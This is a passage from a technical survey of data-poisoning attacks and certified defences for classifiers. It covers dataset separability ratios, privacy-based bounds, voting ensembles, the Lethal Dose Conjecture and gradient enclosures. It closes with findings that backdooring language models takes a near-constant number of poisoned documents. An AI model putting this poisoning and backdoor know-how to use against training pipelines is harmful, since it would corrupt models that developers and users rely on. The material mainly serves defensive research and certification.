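| Enron | 2.9 | 31.9 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
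| Filtered Enron | 0.2 | 33.1 | 33.0 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

(Rises are in percentage points. The clean errors and ratios are for the SVM.)

Both ratios sort the datasets into the same three groups as the attack results do, but they don't give the right order within a group. Adult has the highest ratios, yet its error rose more than that of the other two resistant datasets. MNIST 4–9 has a lower separation/spread than Dogfish but a higher separation/width, and there is no formula for weighing the two. Suya and colleagues acknowledge that the ratios cannot predict how much the error will rise.

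Enron's low ratio of separation to width probably comes from using word counts as features. Suya and colleagues let each poisoned count range between the lowest and highest values in the data. Most emails use any given word rarely, so one email that repeats it many times can set the upper limit far above the typical count. Pixels in digit images, by contrast, are often at or near either end of their range.

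Enron's SVM scores are also distributed very differently from the Gaussians in the theory. If two equally common Gaussian classes had Enron's separation/spread of 1.18, even the best boundary would misclassify about 28% of points, but the clean SVM misclassifies only 2.9% of Enron.

### Clean error is a poor guide

A dataset can be hard to learn and still resist poisoning. On Adult, the clean SVM misclassifies 21.5% of test points, but poisoning raises the error by only 3.2 percentage points. Filtered Enron is easy to learn but also easy to poison. Suya and colleagues made it by removing the 3% of Enron points nearest the clean SVM's boundary, which cut the clean error from 2.9% to 0.2% but the poisoned error only from 34.8% to 33.3%.

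However, Adult fits the pattern only because Suya and colleagues computed the ratios on test points that the clean model classifies correctly. Over all test points, Adult's separation/spread falls from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's, and its separation/width falls from 0.33 to 0.18. Leaving out misclassified points tends to push the class averages apart and reduce the spread, and the clean model misclassifies more than a fifth of Adult's test set.

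They defend this choice by arguing that a rise in error comes from points that the clean model got right, and they note that it makes little difference on the other datasets. When they include every test point, the ratios track the final error instead of the rise. Separation/spread then ranks all seven datasets in order of final error, from MNIST 6–9 at 3.0% to Enron at 34.8%. Part of this agreement is to be expected, because the final error includes the clean error, and classes that overlap more tend to have both a lower ratio and a higher clean error.

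Logistic regression on Adult is harder to explain. Even on correctly classified points, its separation/spread is 4.62, which is lower than Dogfish's 5.03. Yet error rose by 6.8 points on Dogfish and only 2.5 on Adult.

### Changing the data and the feasible set

The seven datasets differ in many ways besides these ratios, so Suya and colleagues also modified MNIST 1–7. In one experiment, they let poisoned pixels exceed the usual maximum of 1 but left the clean images unchanged, so the clean model and its separation/spread of 6.25 stayed the same.

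| Highest poisoned pixel value | Separation/width | Rise in error, SVM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 7.8 |
| 7 | 0.03 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 15.6 |

A larger feasible set can never weaken the optimal attack, so the size of the increase in damage is more informative than the fact that it grew. With a maximum of 5, MNIST 1–7 has the same ratio of separation to width as Dogfish and almost the same rise in error.

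The one-dimensional theory matches the benchmark results less well. In the earlier Gaussian example with a free slope, 3% poison reverses the slope once separation/width falls below 0.03, which makes nearly every prediction wrong. At a maximum of 10, the ratio is 0.02, but error rose by only 15.6 points. Either a linear model with 784 features is harder to reverse, or the attacks failed to find more damaging poison.

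In a second experiment, Suya and colleagues tried to lower separation/spread by replacing the points furthest from the boundary with copies of the 3% of correctly classified points nearest to it. With ten copies of each, separation/spread fell to 4.55 and the rise in error grew from 2.4 to 8.1 points, while the clean error barely changed. Separation/width also fell, from 0.23 to 0.12. That drop alone is unlikely to explain the result, because doubling the pixel range lowered separation/width by the same amount and error rose by only 3.6 points.

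The lower separation/spread may account for the rest, but so may the way the data was built. The test set was modified along with the training set, and about a third of the modified data consisted of copies of the same few borderline points. If the poisoned model got one of these points wrong, it could count as up to 11 errors.

### Filtering and better features

A defender can narrow the feasible set with the distance filter from the previous section. On Enron, the filter raised separation/width from 0.01 to 0.11 and cut the poisoned error from 34.8% to 28.8%, while separation/spread stayed at 1.18. With the filter, Enron had about twice the separation/width of undefended Dogfish, but poisoning still raised its error by 25.6 points. A narrow feasible set is evidently not enough to prevent damage from poisoning when the classes are poorly separated.

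The same filter roughly halved the rise in error on Dogfish, where the ratio of separation to width went from 0.05 to 0.12. On MNIST 1–7, Suya and colleagues raised the poison ratio to 10% because 3% did so little damage. There the filter reduced the rise in error from 7.7 points to 1.0 but doubled the clean error from 1.2% to 2.4%.

Better features can raise both ratios. Suya and colleagues trained neural networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, and used the networks' features to train linear models that tell trucks from ships. They compared a small network, LeNet, with a deeper one, ResNet-18, whose training they stopped after different numbers of epochs (passes through the data). Poisoned features had to stay within the range of the clean ones. As the features improved, both ratios rose and poisoning did less damage. The correlation between each ratio and the rise in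 error from poisoning was −0.98.

These networks had already seen trucks and ships during training, so Suya and colleagues repeated the experiment without those two classes. The correlations weakened to −0.66 for separation/spread and −0.90 for separation/width. When they left out LeNet, the correlations were −0.90 and −0.99, respectively.

The number of epochs predicted the rise in error just as well, with correlations among the ResNet-18 models of −0.95 in the first experiment and −0.99 in the second. Anything that improves steadily with training would therefore correlate strongly with resistance here, whether or not it causes resistance. Suya (2023), in the blog post *NeurIPS 2023*, calls these findings preliminary.

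### Proven minimums for MNIST 1–7 and Dogfish

The evidence so far depends on how well the attacks work, but the loss-comparison bound does not. Suya and colleagues had earlier computed this bound for SVMs on two of these datasets, MNIST 1–7 and Dogfish. MNIST 1–7 has 13,007 clean training points and Dogfish has 1,800, so their proven minimum poison counts are easier to compare as poison ratios.

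| Dataset | Test error of the model produced | Proven minimum ratio | Ratio the attack used |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 5.4% | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| | 9.8% | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| | 14.1% | 37.7% | 47.6% |
| Dogfish | 10.2% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| | 18.0% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| | 28.3% | 4.6% | 9.4% |

At about 10% error, the minimum poison ratio is about 35 times as high for MNIST 1–7 (3,850 poison points) as for Dogfish (15 poison points). On MNIST 1–7, 3% poison cannot produce any of the three models, which agrees with the benchmark results.

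However, each minimum applies to a single model. The approximate certificate from the previous section covers every model, but it does not rule out a much better attack.

The difference between the two datasets fits their separation/width ratios, which are 0.23 for MNIST 1–7 and 0.05 for Dogfish. A wide feasible set lets each added point offset more of the target's extra loss, which lowers the bound. The separation/spread ratios differ much less, at 6.25 and 5.14.

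Dogfish also has more features (2,048) than clean training points (1,800), a weakness that neither ratio measures directly. A linear model can therefore fit the training points well and still misclassify many test images. Such a model has little extra loss on the clean training data, so producing it probably takes little poison.

This also makes the damage on Dogfish hard to measure. Suya and colleagues report in an appendix that 3% poison raised its test error from 0.8% to 31.8%, while the error on clean training points reached only 6.5%. They conclude that the attacks, which had access to the test points, overfitted to those points. They therefore considered both training and test errors when reporting how vulnerable the benchmarks are.

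The true error on new images is probably between 6.5% and 31.8%, because the model is fit to the training points and the attack targets the test points. Dogfish's test error alone rose by 31 points. Counting only that would put Dogfish next to Enron, although Dogfish's separation/spread is more than four times as high.

### How much the attacks and the measure matter

Low damage from four attacks would be stronger evidence of resistance if the attacks were independent. Three of them need a target model, and Suya and colleagues generated the targets for all three by flipping labels. They tried targets with error rates from 5% to 70% and kept the best result, but none of the three attacks would have tried a kind of target that label flipping never produces. In Lu and colleagues' experiments on ten-class MNIST, changing the target increased the damage far more than changing the attack while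 keeping the same target.

Several of the attacks on Enron were certainly not optimal, because they did less damage at higher poison ratios, which an optimal attack never does under the conditions of Theorem 4.5. A better attack on Enron would strengthen the contrast between Enron and the resistant datasets, but a better attack on MNIST 1–7 would weaken it.

The grouping also depends on measuring damage by the absolute rise in error. MNIST 6–9 counts as resistant because its error rose only from 0.3% to 3.0%, but the poisoned classifier makes ten times as many mistakes. Using the figures in the benchmark table, error grew about 11-fold on Dogfish and 12-fold on Enron, so the three datasets look similar when measured by relative growth. Error on MNIST 4–9, in the middle group, grew only 2.5-fold. Suya and colleagues accept that relative growth may matter more in security-critical uses and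 leave it to future work.

They also say that their benchmark results show correlation, not causation. They suspect a causal link because the same factors appear in their theory and because changing them on MNIST 1–7 changed the damage gradually. This is convincing for the feasible set. The case for separation/spread depends more on the Gaussian theory and the experiment with copied points.

### Other learners and later studies

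With more than two classes, Suya and colleagues compute the ratios for pairs of classes and report the lowest values. On all ten MNIST digits, logistic regression has a separation/spread of 1.15 and a separation/width of 0.02. The unclipped attack by Lu and colleagues raised its error by 22.9 points, which also seems consistent with the low ratios, but clipping the pixels halved the increase.

For neural networks, Suya and colleagues treat the last layer as a linear model and compute the ratios on features from a cleanly trained network. They took the attack results at 3% poison from other papers.

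| Data and network | Attack | Separation/spread | Separation/width | Rise in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | TGDA | 4.58 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | TGDA | 0.24 | 0.01 | 4.3 |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | Gradient cancelling | 4.58 | 0.10 | 9.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Gradient cancelling | 6.36 | 0.24 | 13.7 |

The first two rows fit the expected pattern, but the last two contradict it because CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 has higher ratios than MNIST, yet the attacks damaged it more. Suya and colleagues suggest that the ratios may not be comparable between very different networks, or that the attacks may not reflect the true vulnerability. Their measure of feasible width is also questionable here, because it uses the range of clean features and poisoned images can produce features outside that range.

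No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have recomputed the two ratios on new datasets. Costa and colleagues come closest. They attacked undefended logistic regression on eight other datasets, and the damage also varied widely. At 5% poison, accuracy fell by 1.4 points on the Biopsy breast cancer data, 13.2 on banknotes and 26.0 on Spambase. As with Enron, the spam data was the most vulnerable.

The smallest drop, 1.2 points, was on stock market data, where the clean model was right only 51% of the time. This drop isn't evidence of resistance, because the model had almost no predictive skill to lose.

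Costa and colleagues suggest that the differences may depend on how far clean points lie from the boundary and how strongly feasible points can move the model. These factors are close to the ideas behind the two ratios, but the researchers did not measure either one and say that their results do not establish a general rule. They add that such comparisons depend on scaling and regularisation. They summed the loss and used the same penalty for every dataset, so the penalty had more influence on the smaller datasets.

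Results are less consistent for a weaker attack. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, randomly changed 5% of training labels in MNIST and in Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. The accuracy of a linear SVM fell by 2.75 points on MNIST and 5.15 on Fashion-MNIST. Logistic regression instead lost more accuracy on MNIST (2.40 points) than on Fashion-MNIST (1.90). The experiment used one random seed, and with 2,000 test images, the 0.50-point gap for logistic regression is only ten images. The experiment also cannot test separation/width, because random label changes don't use the feasible range.

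It is still unknown whether resistant datasets would withstand a better attack. In 128 attempts, the global solver used by Costa and colleagues never proved an attack optimal. At 5% poison on Spambase, the solver's best upper bound on the clean training loss was only 6% above the loss under the best attack found. On Biopsy, which had looked far more resistant, the gap was 62%.

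## What minimums hold for private learners, voting ensembles and neural networks?

The minimum poison counts so far depend on training ending at the lowest point of a convex objective or, for networks, at a point where the gradient is zero. A training procedure can also impose a minimum by limiting how much one training point can influence the result. A large change then takes many poisoned points, whatever the shape of the loss. Depending on the procedure, the guarantee may cover the expected damage, a single prediction or the model's parameters.

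### Noise limits the expected damage

A differentially private learner adds random noise during training so that the model reveals little about any one person in the data. Training twice on the same data therefore gives two different models. Under the privacy guarantee, changing one training point multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^p, where an outcome is any set of models and the designer chooses p. Most papers write ε instead of p, but this report uses ε for the poison ratio. At p = 0.1, changing one point can raise a probability of 10% to at most 11.05%.

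Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turn this guarantee into a minimum number of poison points. Their attacker may add, delete or edit points, and gives every model a cost that is never negative, such as half the squared distance from a target. The attacker wants a low expected cost, averaged over the learner's noise. The proof has three steps:

1. The expected cost is the integral, over all thresholds a ≥ 0, of the probability that the cost exceeds a.
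2. One changed point can divide each of these probabilities by at most e^p, so it can divide the expected cost by at most e^p.
3. After m changes, the expected cost has fallen by a factor of at most e^(mp).

Cutting the cost tenfold therefore requires m ≥ ln 10/p. At p = 0.1 this is 23.03, so the attacker has to change at least 24 points.

The same argument limits increases in error. If a private learner with p = 0.1 has an expected test error of 2%, raising it to 20% also takes at least 24 changes. This minimum covers every model the attacker might induce, so calculating it doesn't require finding the harmful model that is easiest to induce. The argument also applies to rare harmful outcomes. If training on clean data has a 1% chance of producing a harmful model, raising that chance to 50% takes at least (ln 50)/0.1 changes, which rounds up to 40.

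The formula does not contain N, so the minimum is 24 whether there are a thousand clean points or a million. But with more data, a small p requires less noise. Suppose the learner minimises the average loss plus (C/2)‖w‖² and then adds noise to the parameters. If no point's gradient is longer than 1, changing one of N points moves the noiseless solution by at most 2/(N·C). The noise must be proportional to this distance divided by p. With a fixed amount of noise, p therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and the minimum number of poison points grows in proportion to N. With a fixed amount of data, halving p doubles the minimum but also doubles the noise, which reduces accuracy. The calculation also requires limits on the features, since otherwise one point's gradient could be arbitrarily long.

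Private training of neural networks usually gives a weaker guarantee, in which each probability may also shift by a small amount δ. Ma and colleagues' lower bound on the attacker's expected cost can then fall to zero after enough changes to the training data. For example, if the cost on clean data is half its largest possible value, the privacy parameter p is 0.1 and δ is 0.00001, the bound reaches zero at 86 changes. With δ = 0, no number of changes can bring a positive expected cost to zero.

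Ma and colleagues' own attacks reduced the expected cost much less than the bound allows. On a two-dimensional dataset of 317 points with p = 0.1, changing 10 points left an expected cost of 3.43. Changing all 317 lowered it to 1.20, although the bound for that many changes is practically zero. They suggest that the attacks may be too weak, or that the bound is loose because it uses only the learner's privacy property. The noise probably explains part of the gap, since it moves the model away from the target whatever the data.

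### Voting protects individual predictions

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits each point's influence by splitting up the training data. A hash function, which is a fixed rule for turning a labelled point into a number, assigns every point to one of k groups. The learner trains a separate model on each group, and the models vote on every prediction. A point's group depends only on the point itself, so an added point doesn't move any others and can affect only one model's vote.

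Suppose that 25 models vote on an image, with 15 votes for cat, 8 for dog and 2 for ship. Three added points can turn at most three cat votes into dog votes, and cat still wins by 12 to 11. A fourth could make dog win by 12 to 11. The attacker needs at least four added points to change the prediction to dog, and at least seven to change it to ship. Editing a point amounts to deleting one point and inserting another, which can affect two voters, so two edits might be enough for dog.

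This argument requires only that a voter always gives the same prediction when trained on the same data. Fixing the random seed ensures this. The voters can be neural networks, and their training need not converge. The minimum may be too low, though, because it assumes that one point is enough to control a voter.

Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the MNIST test images against more than 500 images added to the training set, and at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images against nine. These additions are about 0.8% and 0.02% of the training sets. No poison set within the budget can change a certified prediction, so if half of the predictions are both certified and correct, no attack of that size can push accuracy below 50%.

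To survive 500 insertions, an ensemble needs a lead of at least 1,000 votes, and therefore at least 1,000 voters. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so the average voter trains on at most 60. These small training sets cause the loss of accuracy, such as the 2.38 percentage points that Lu and colleagues lost with 3,000 voters. On harder data, small training sets reduce accuracy more, and the voters also disagree more, which narrows the leads.

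The minimum for voting ensembles also applies to backdoor attacks. In a backdoor attack, the poison teaches the model to respond to a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, and the attacker later adds the trigger to test inputs. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the trigger must not already fool an ensemble trained on clean data.

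A related defence, bagging, trains each voter on a random sample of the data. If each sample has 100 draws from 50,000 points, and the attacker has replaced 100 of those points, about 18% of the samples contain a replaced point. Suppose the leading class would get 75% of the votes on clean data and the runner-up 20%. At worst, the attack moves about 18% of the votes from the leading class to the runner-up. The leading class still wins by about 57% to 38%, so the prediction does not change.

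In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) combine bagging with random noise on features, labels and test inputs. The noise helps when the attacker can only alter points slightly, because it makes an altered point hard to distinguish from the original. A sample that contains altered points then gives the attacker only partial control over its voter. The method groups the samples by how much the attacker could have changed them, bounds the effect within each group, and weights the bounds by how common each group is. It assumes that the attacker can replace points but not insert or delete them.

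### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), Wang, Levine and Feizi conjecture that the largest amount of poison any learner can tolerate on a given test point is N/n, up to a constant factor. Here N is the number of training points, and n is the number of clean examples that the most data-efficient learner needs to predict that test point accurately. If N is 50,000 and n is 500, the limit is on the order of 100 poisoned points.

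Half of the claim follows from voting. If the data is split into about N/n groups, each voter gets roughly the n examples it needs. When the voters are right clearly more often than not, the attacker must corrupt a fixed share of them, which takes a number of points proportional to N/n. The other half, that no learner can do substantially better, is harder to prove. Suya and colleagues report proofs for two idealised problems, bijection uncovering and instance memorization, but it remains a conjecture for learning in general.

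Instance memorization shows why N/n is plausible. Suppose there are 100 equally common inputs, and knowing the label of one doesn't help predict the labels of the others. A learner has to see an input at least once to know its label, so it typically needs on the order of 100 examples (n). In a training set of 10,000 points (N), each input appears about 100 times. If an attacker adds N/n = 100 copies of one input with the wrong label, the learner can't tell which label is correct.

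(In bijection uncovering, the learner has to work out an unknown one-to-one matching between inputs and labels, so knowing some labels does help with others.)

The conjecture concerns one test point at a time. Suya and colleagues argue that it may therefore overstate the power of indiscriminate attacks, since one poison set may not be able to damage many test points at once. In the memorization example, making one input ambiguous takes 100 poison points, but making half of the inputs ambiguous takes 5,000.

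Because its constant is unknown, the conjecture cannot give a minimum for a real dataset, but it does suggest how to improve voting. A base learner that needs half as many examples allows twice as many voters, which roughly doubles the poison the ensemble can tolerate.

### Enclosing every model that training could reach

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) analyses ordinary gradient training, whereas privacy and voting both change the learner. The method computes an enclosure, a region that contains every parameter vector training could produce under a given poison budget. A target outside the enclosure is unreachable within that budget.

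The simplest enclosure is a lower and an upper limit for each parameter. Both start at the parameter's initial value. At every training step, the method finds the lowest and highest gradient each point could have, given the current limits, and assumes the worst about the points the attacker may have poisoned. It then moves the limits accordingly.

A regression with one parameter shows the calculation. There are 100 clean points, all at x = 1 and y = 1, and the learner fits y = wx. It starts at w = 0 and takes steps of 0.1 times the average gradient over all the data. The attacker may replace one point with anything. The learner clips every gradient to between −1 and 1 to keep that point's influence finite.

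At w = 0, each clean point has gradient −1. The replaced point can have any gradient from −1 to 1, so the average lies between −1 and −0.98, and the new slope w lies between 0.098 and 0.1. Clean points have gradient w − 1, which now lies between −0.902 and −0.9. For the upper limit at the second step, the method starts from the highest slope, 0.1, and uses the lowest clean gradient, −0.902. No model has both, because clean points have that gradient only at a slope of 0.098, so the enclosure becomes wider than the range the attacker can produce.

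| Training steps | Slopes the attacker can produce | Enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.098 to 0.100 | 0.098 to 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.1863 to 0.1901 | 0.1861 to 0.1903 |
| 10 | 0.641 to 0.654 | 0.632 to 0.663 |
| 30 | 0.947 to 0.966 | 0.795 to 1.118 |

After 30 steps, the enclosure proves that a slope of 0.7 is unreachable. A slope of 0.85 is also unreachable, but the enclosure is too loose to show it. In this problem the clean data brings different slopes closer together, so the true range settles at a width of about 0.02. The interval calculation does not record which gradient goes with which slope, and its error grows by about 10% per step.

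The limits are also looser for models with many parameters, because the method picks the worst poisoned points separately for each parameter, while a real attacker has to use the same points for all of them. The limits tend to loosen exponentially as the network gets deeper, and they are especially loose for the usual loss with more than two classes. Sosnin and colleagues often need larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual to get a useful result.

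An enclosure does not require training to converge, unlike the gradient conditions for networks in the earlier sections. But it assumes fixed initial parameters, data order and training settings, so a different random seed needs a new calculation. It can also certify predictions. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class, over all parameters in the enclosure, is above the highest possible score of every other class, no poison within the budget can change the prediction.

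In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) measured how loose the intervals are. They trained a ten-parameter SVM on 128 points and let the attacker flip one label, so they could try every possible flip. The widths of the ten intervals added up to 339.7. A solver that treated the whole training run as one optimisation problem reduced the total to 15.3, and actual flips reached both ends of every narrower interval. Computing the original intervals took about two seconds, while the solver took 54 minutes.

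Exact calculation is still limited. The solver in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) handled only linear models in its experiments. On a dataset of 100 points, it could prove an attack optimal within an hour only when the budget was below six label flips.

Intervals can handle larger models, with restrictions. Sosnin and colleagues fine-tuned a small convolutional network on retinal scans, training only the final dense layer on batches of 6,000 images. Half of each batch came from a class that the attacker might have mislabelled. The certified accuracy stayed above that of the original model until about 600 labels per batch could be wrong. The attacker's budget applies to each batch, not to the whole dataset. They also fine-tuned the dense layers of a network that predicts steering angles from camera images.

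These calculations don't affect accuracy when the attacker can alter points only slightly, because training stays the same. If the attacker can insert arbitrary points, the learner has to clip its gradients, which can lower accuracy.

On MNIST with flipped labels, the enclosures never gave a stronger guarantee than voting. They took a few seconds to compute, compared with about 20 hours to train the 3,000 voters. So for now the strongest guarantees come from changing the learner, and enclosures are mainly useful for checking a model someone intends to train anyway.

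### Some predictions are much harder to poison than others

In a voting ensemble, the vote count gives each test point its own minimum poison count. Xu and colleagues, in a September 2026 revision of their study, ran attacks to look for similar differences between test points in ordinary networks. With 1% poison, their main attack, gradient matching, made the network assign a CIFAR-10 plane to a chosen wrong class 79% of the time, averaged over 900 combinations of image and class. The attack succeeded in all eight runs for 59% of the combinations and failed in most runs for 17%.

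Ergodic prediction accuracy measures how consistently clean training gets a test image right. It is the share of correct predictions over 40 epochs in each of 100 training runs with different initial weights. For planes, the attack succeeded 93.83% of the time on the 50 images with the lowest scores and 47.28% on the 50 with the highest. A variant needs no true label because it uses the share of the most frequent prediction instead.

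The model's final confidence was a poor substitute for the scores. Among images that the model classified with at least 98% confidence, the attack still succeeded about 90% of the time on those with lower scores.

In a test with ten easy and ten hard images, attacks on the easy ones succeeded 70% of the time with 0.1% poison. On the hard ones, raising the poison from 1% to 5% increased success only from 64% to 73%. The Lethal Dose Conjecture suggests a difference in this direction, since a test point that takes fewer examples to learn should tolerate more poison.

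However, these contrasts compare only extremes. Over 200 randomly chosen planes, the correlation between the score and the success of gradient matching was only −0.14, although it was −0.51 for another attack. On TinyImageNet, gradient matching succeeded less often on the images with the lowest scores than on those with the highest, contrary to the ranking. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, as each class has only 500 training images. The scores are predictions about known attacks and do not prove a minimum poison count for any image.

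### Near-constant counts in language models

Many minimums in the earlier sections are poison ratios, so the number of poison points required grows with the clean set. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, however, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model stayed nearly constant. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, with more text for the larger models. The clean data grew about 43-fold over this range, so the required poison ratio fell by roughly the same factor. They saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

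This is consistent with the earlier minimums because those depend on how badly the target fits the clean data. In the loss-comparison bound, the numerator is the target's extra loss summed over all clean points. Suppose one poisoned point can offset at most 2 units of loss. A target that raises the average clean loss by 0.01 then needs at least 5,000 poisoned points when there are one million clean points, and 50,000 when there are ten million. A backdoored model behaves normally unless the trigger appears, and clean text hardly ever contains the trigger. If the model's total extra loss on clean data is 20 at both dataset sizes, the bound stays at 10 poisoned points.

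Suppose a linear classifier has one feature that records whether the trigger is present, with value 0 at every clean point and 1 at poisoned points. The feature's weight v then has no effect on the clean loss, so without a penalty, the clean points contribute nothing to the gradient in v, however many there are.

A penalty of (C/2)v² on the average loss brings back the dependence on N. Each poisoned point can pull on v with a strength of at most 1 under the logistic or hinge loss, while the penalty pulls back with (N + m)·C·v. The attacker therefore needs

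m ≥ N·C·v / (1 − C·v)

With C = 0.0001 and v = 5, this is 501 points for N = 1,000,000 and 5,003 for N = 10,000,000. Souly and colleagues instead report near-constant counts at the sizes they tested. But language models are not linear, and pretraining usually stops well before the gradient reaches zero, so neither version of the formula is proven to hold for them.

The Lethal Dose Conjecture also still stands, although under it the amount of poison a learner can tolerate grows with the training set size N. The conjecture describes the best possible learner, and ordinary pretraining may tolerate far less. To tolerate more poison as the data grows, a developer using voting would have to pretrain many separate models, each on a small part of the text.
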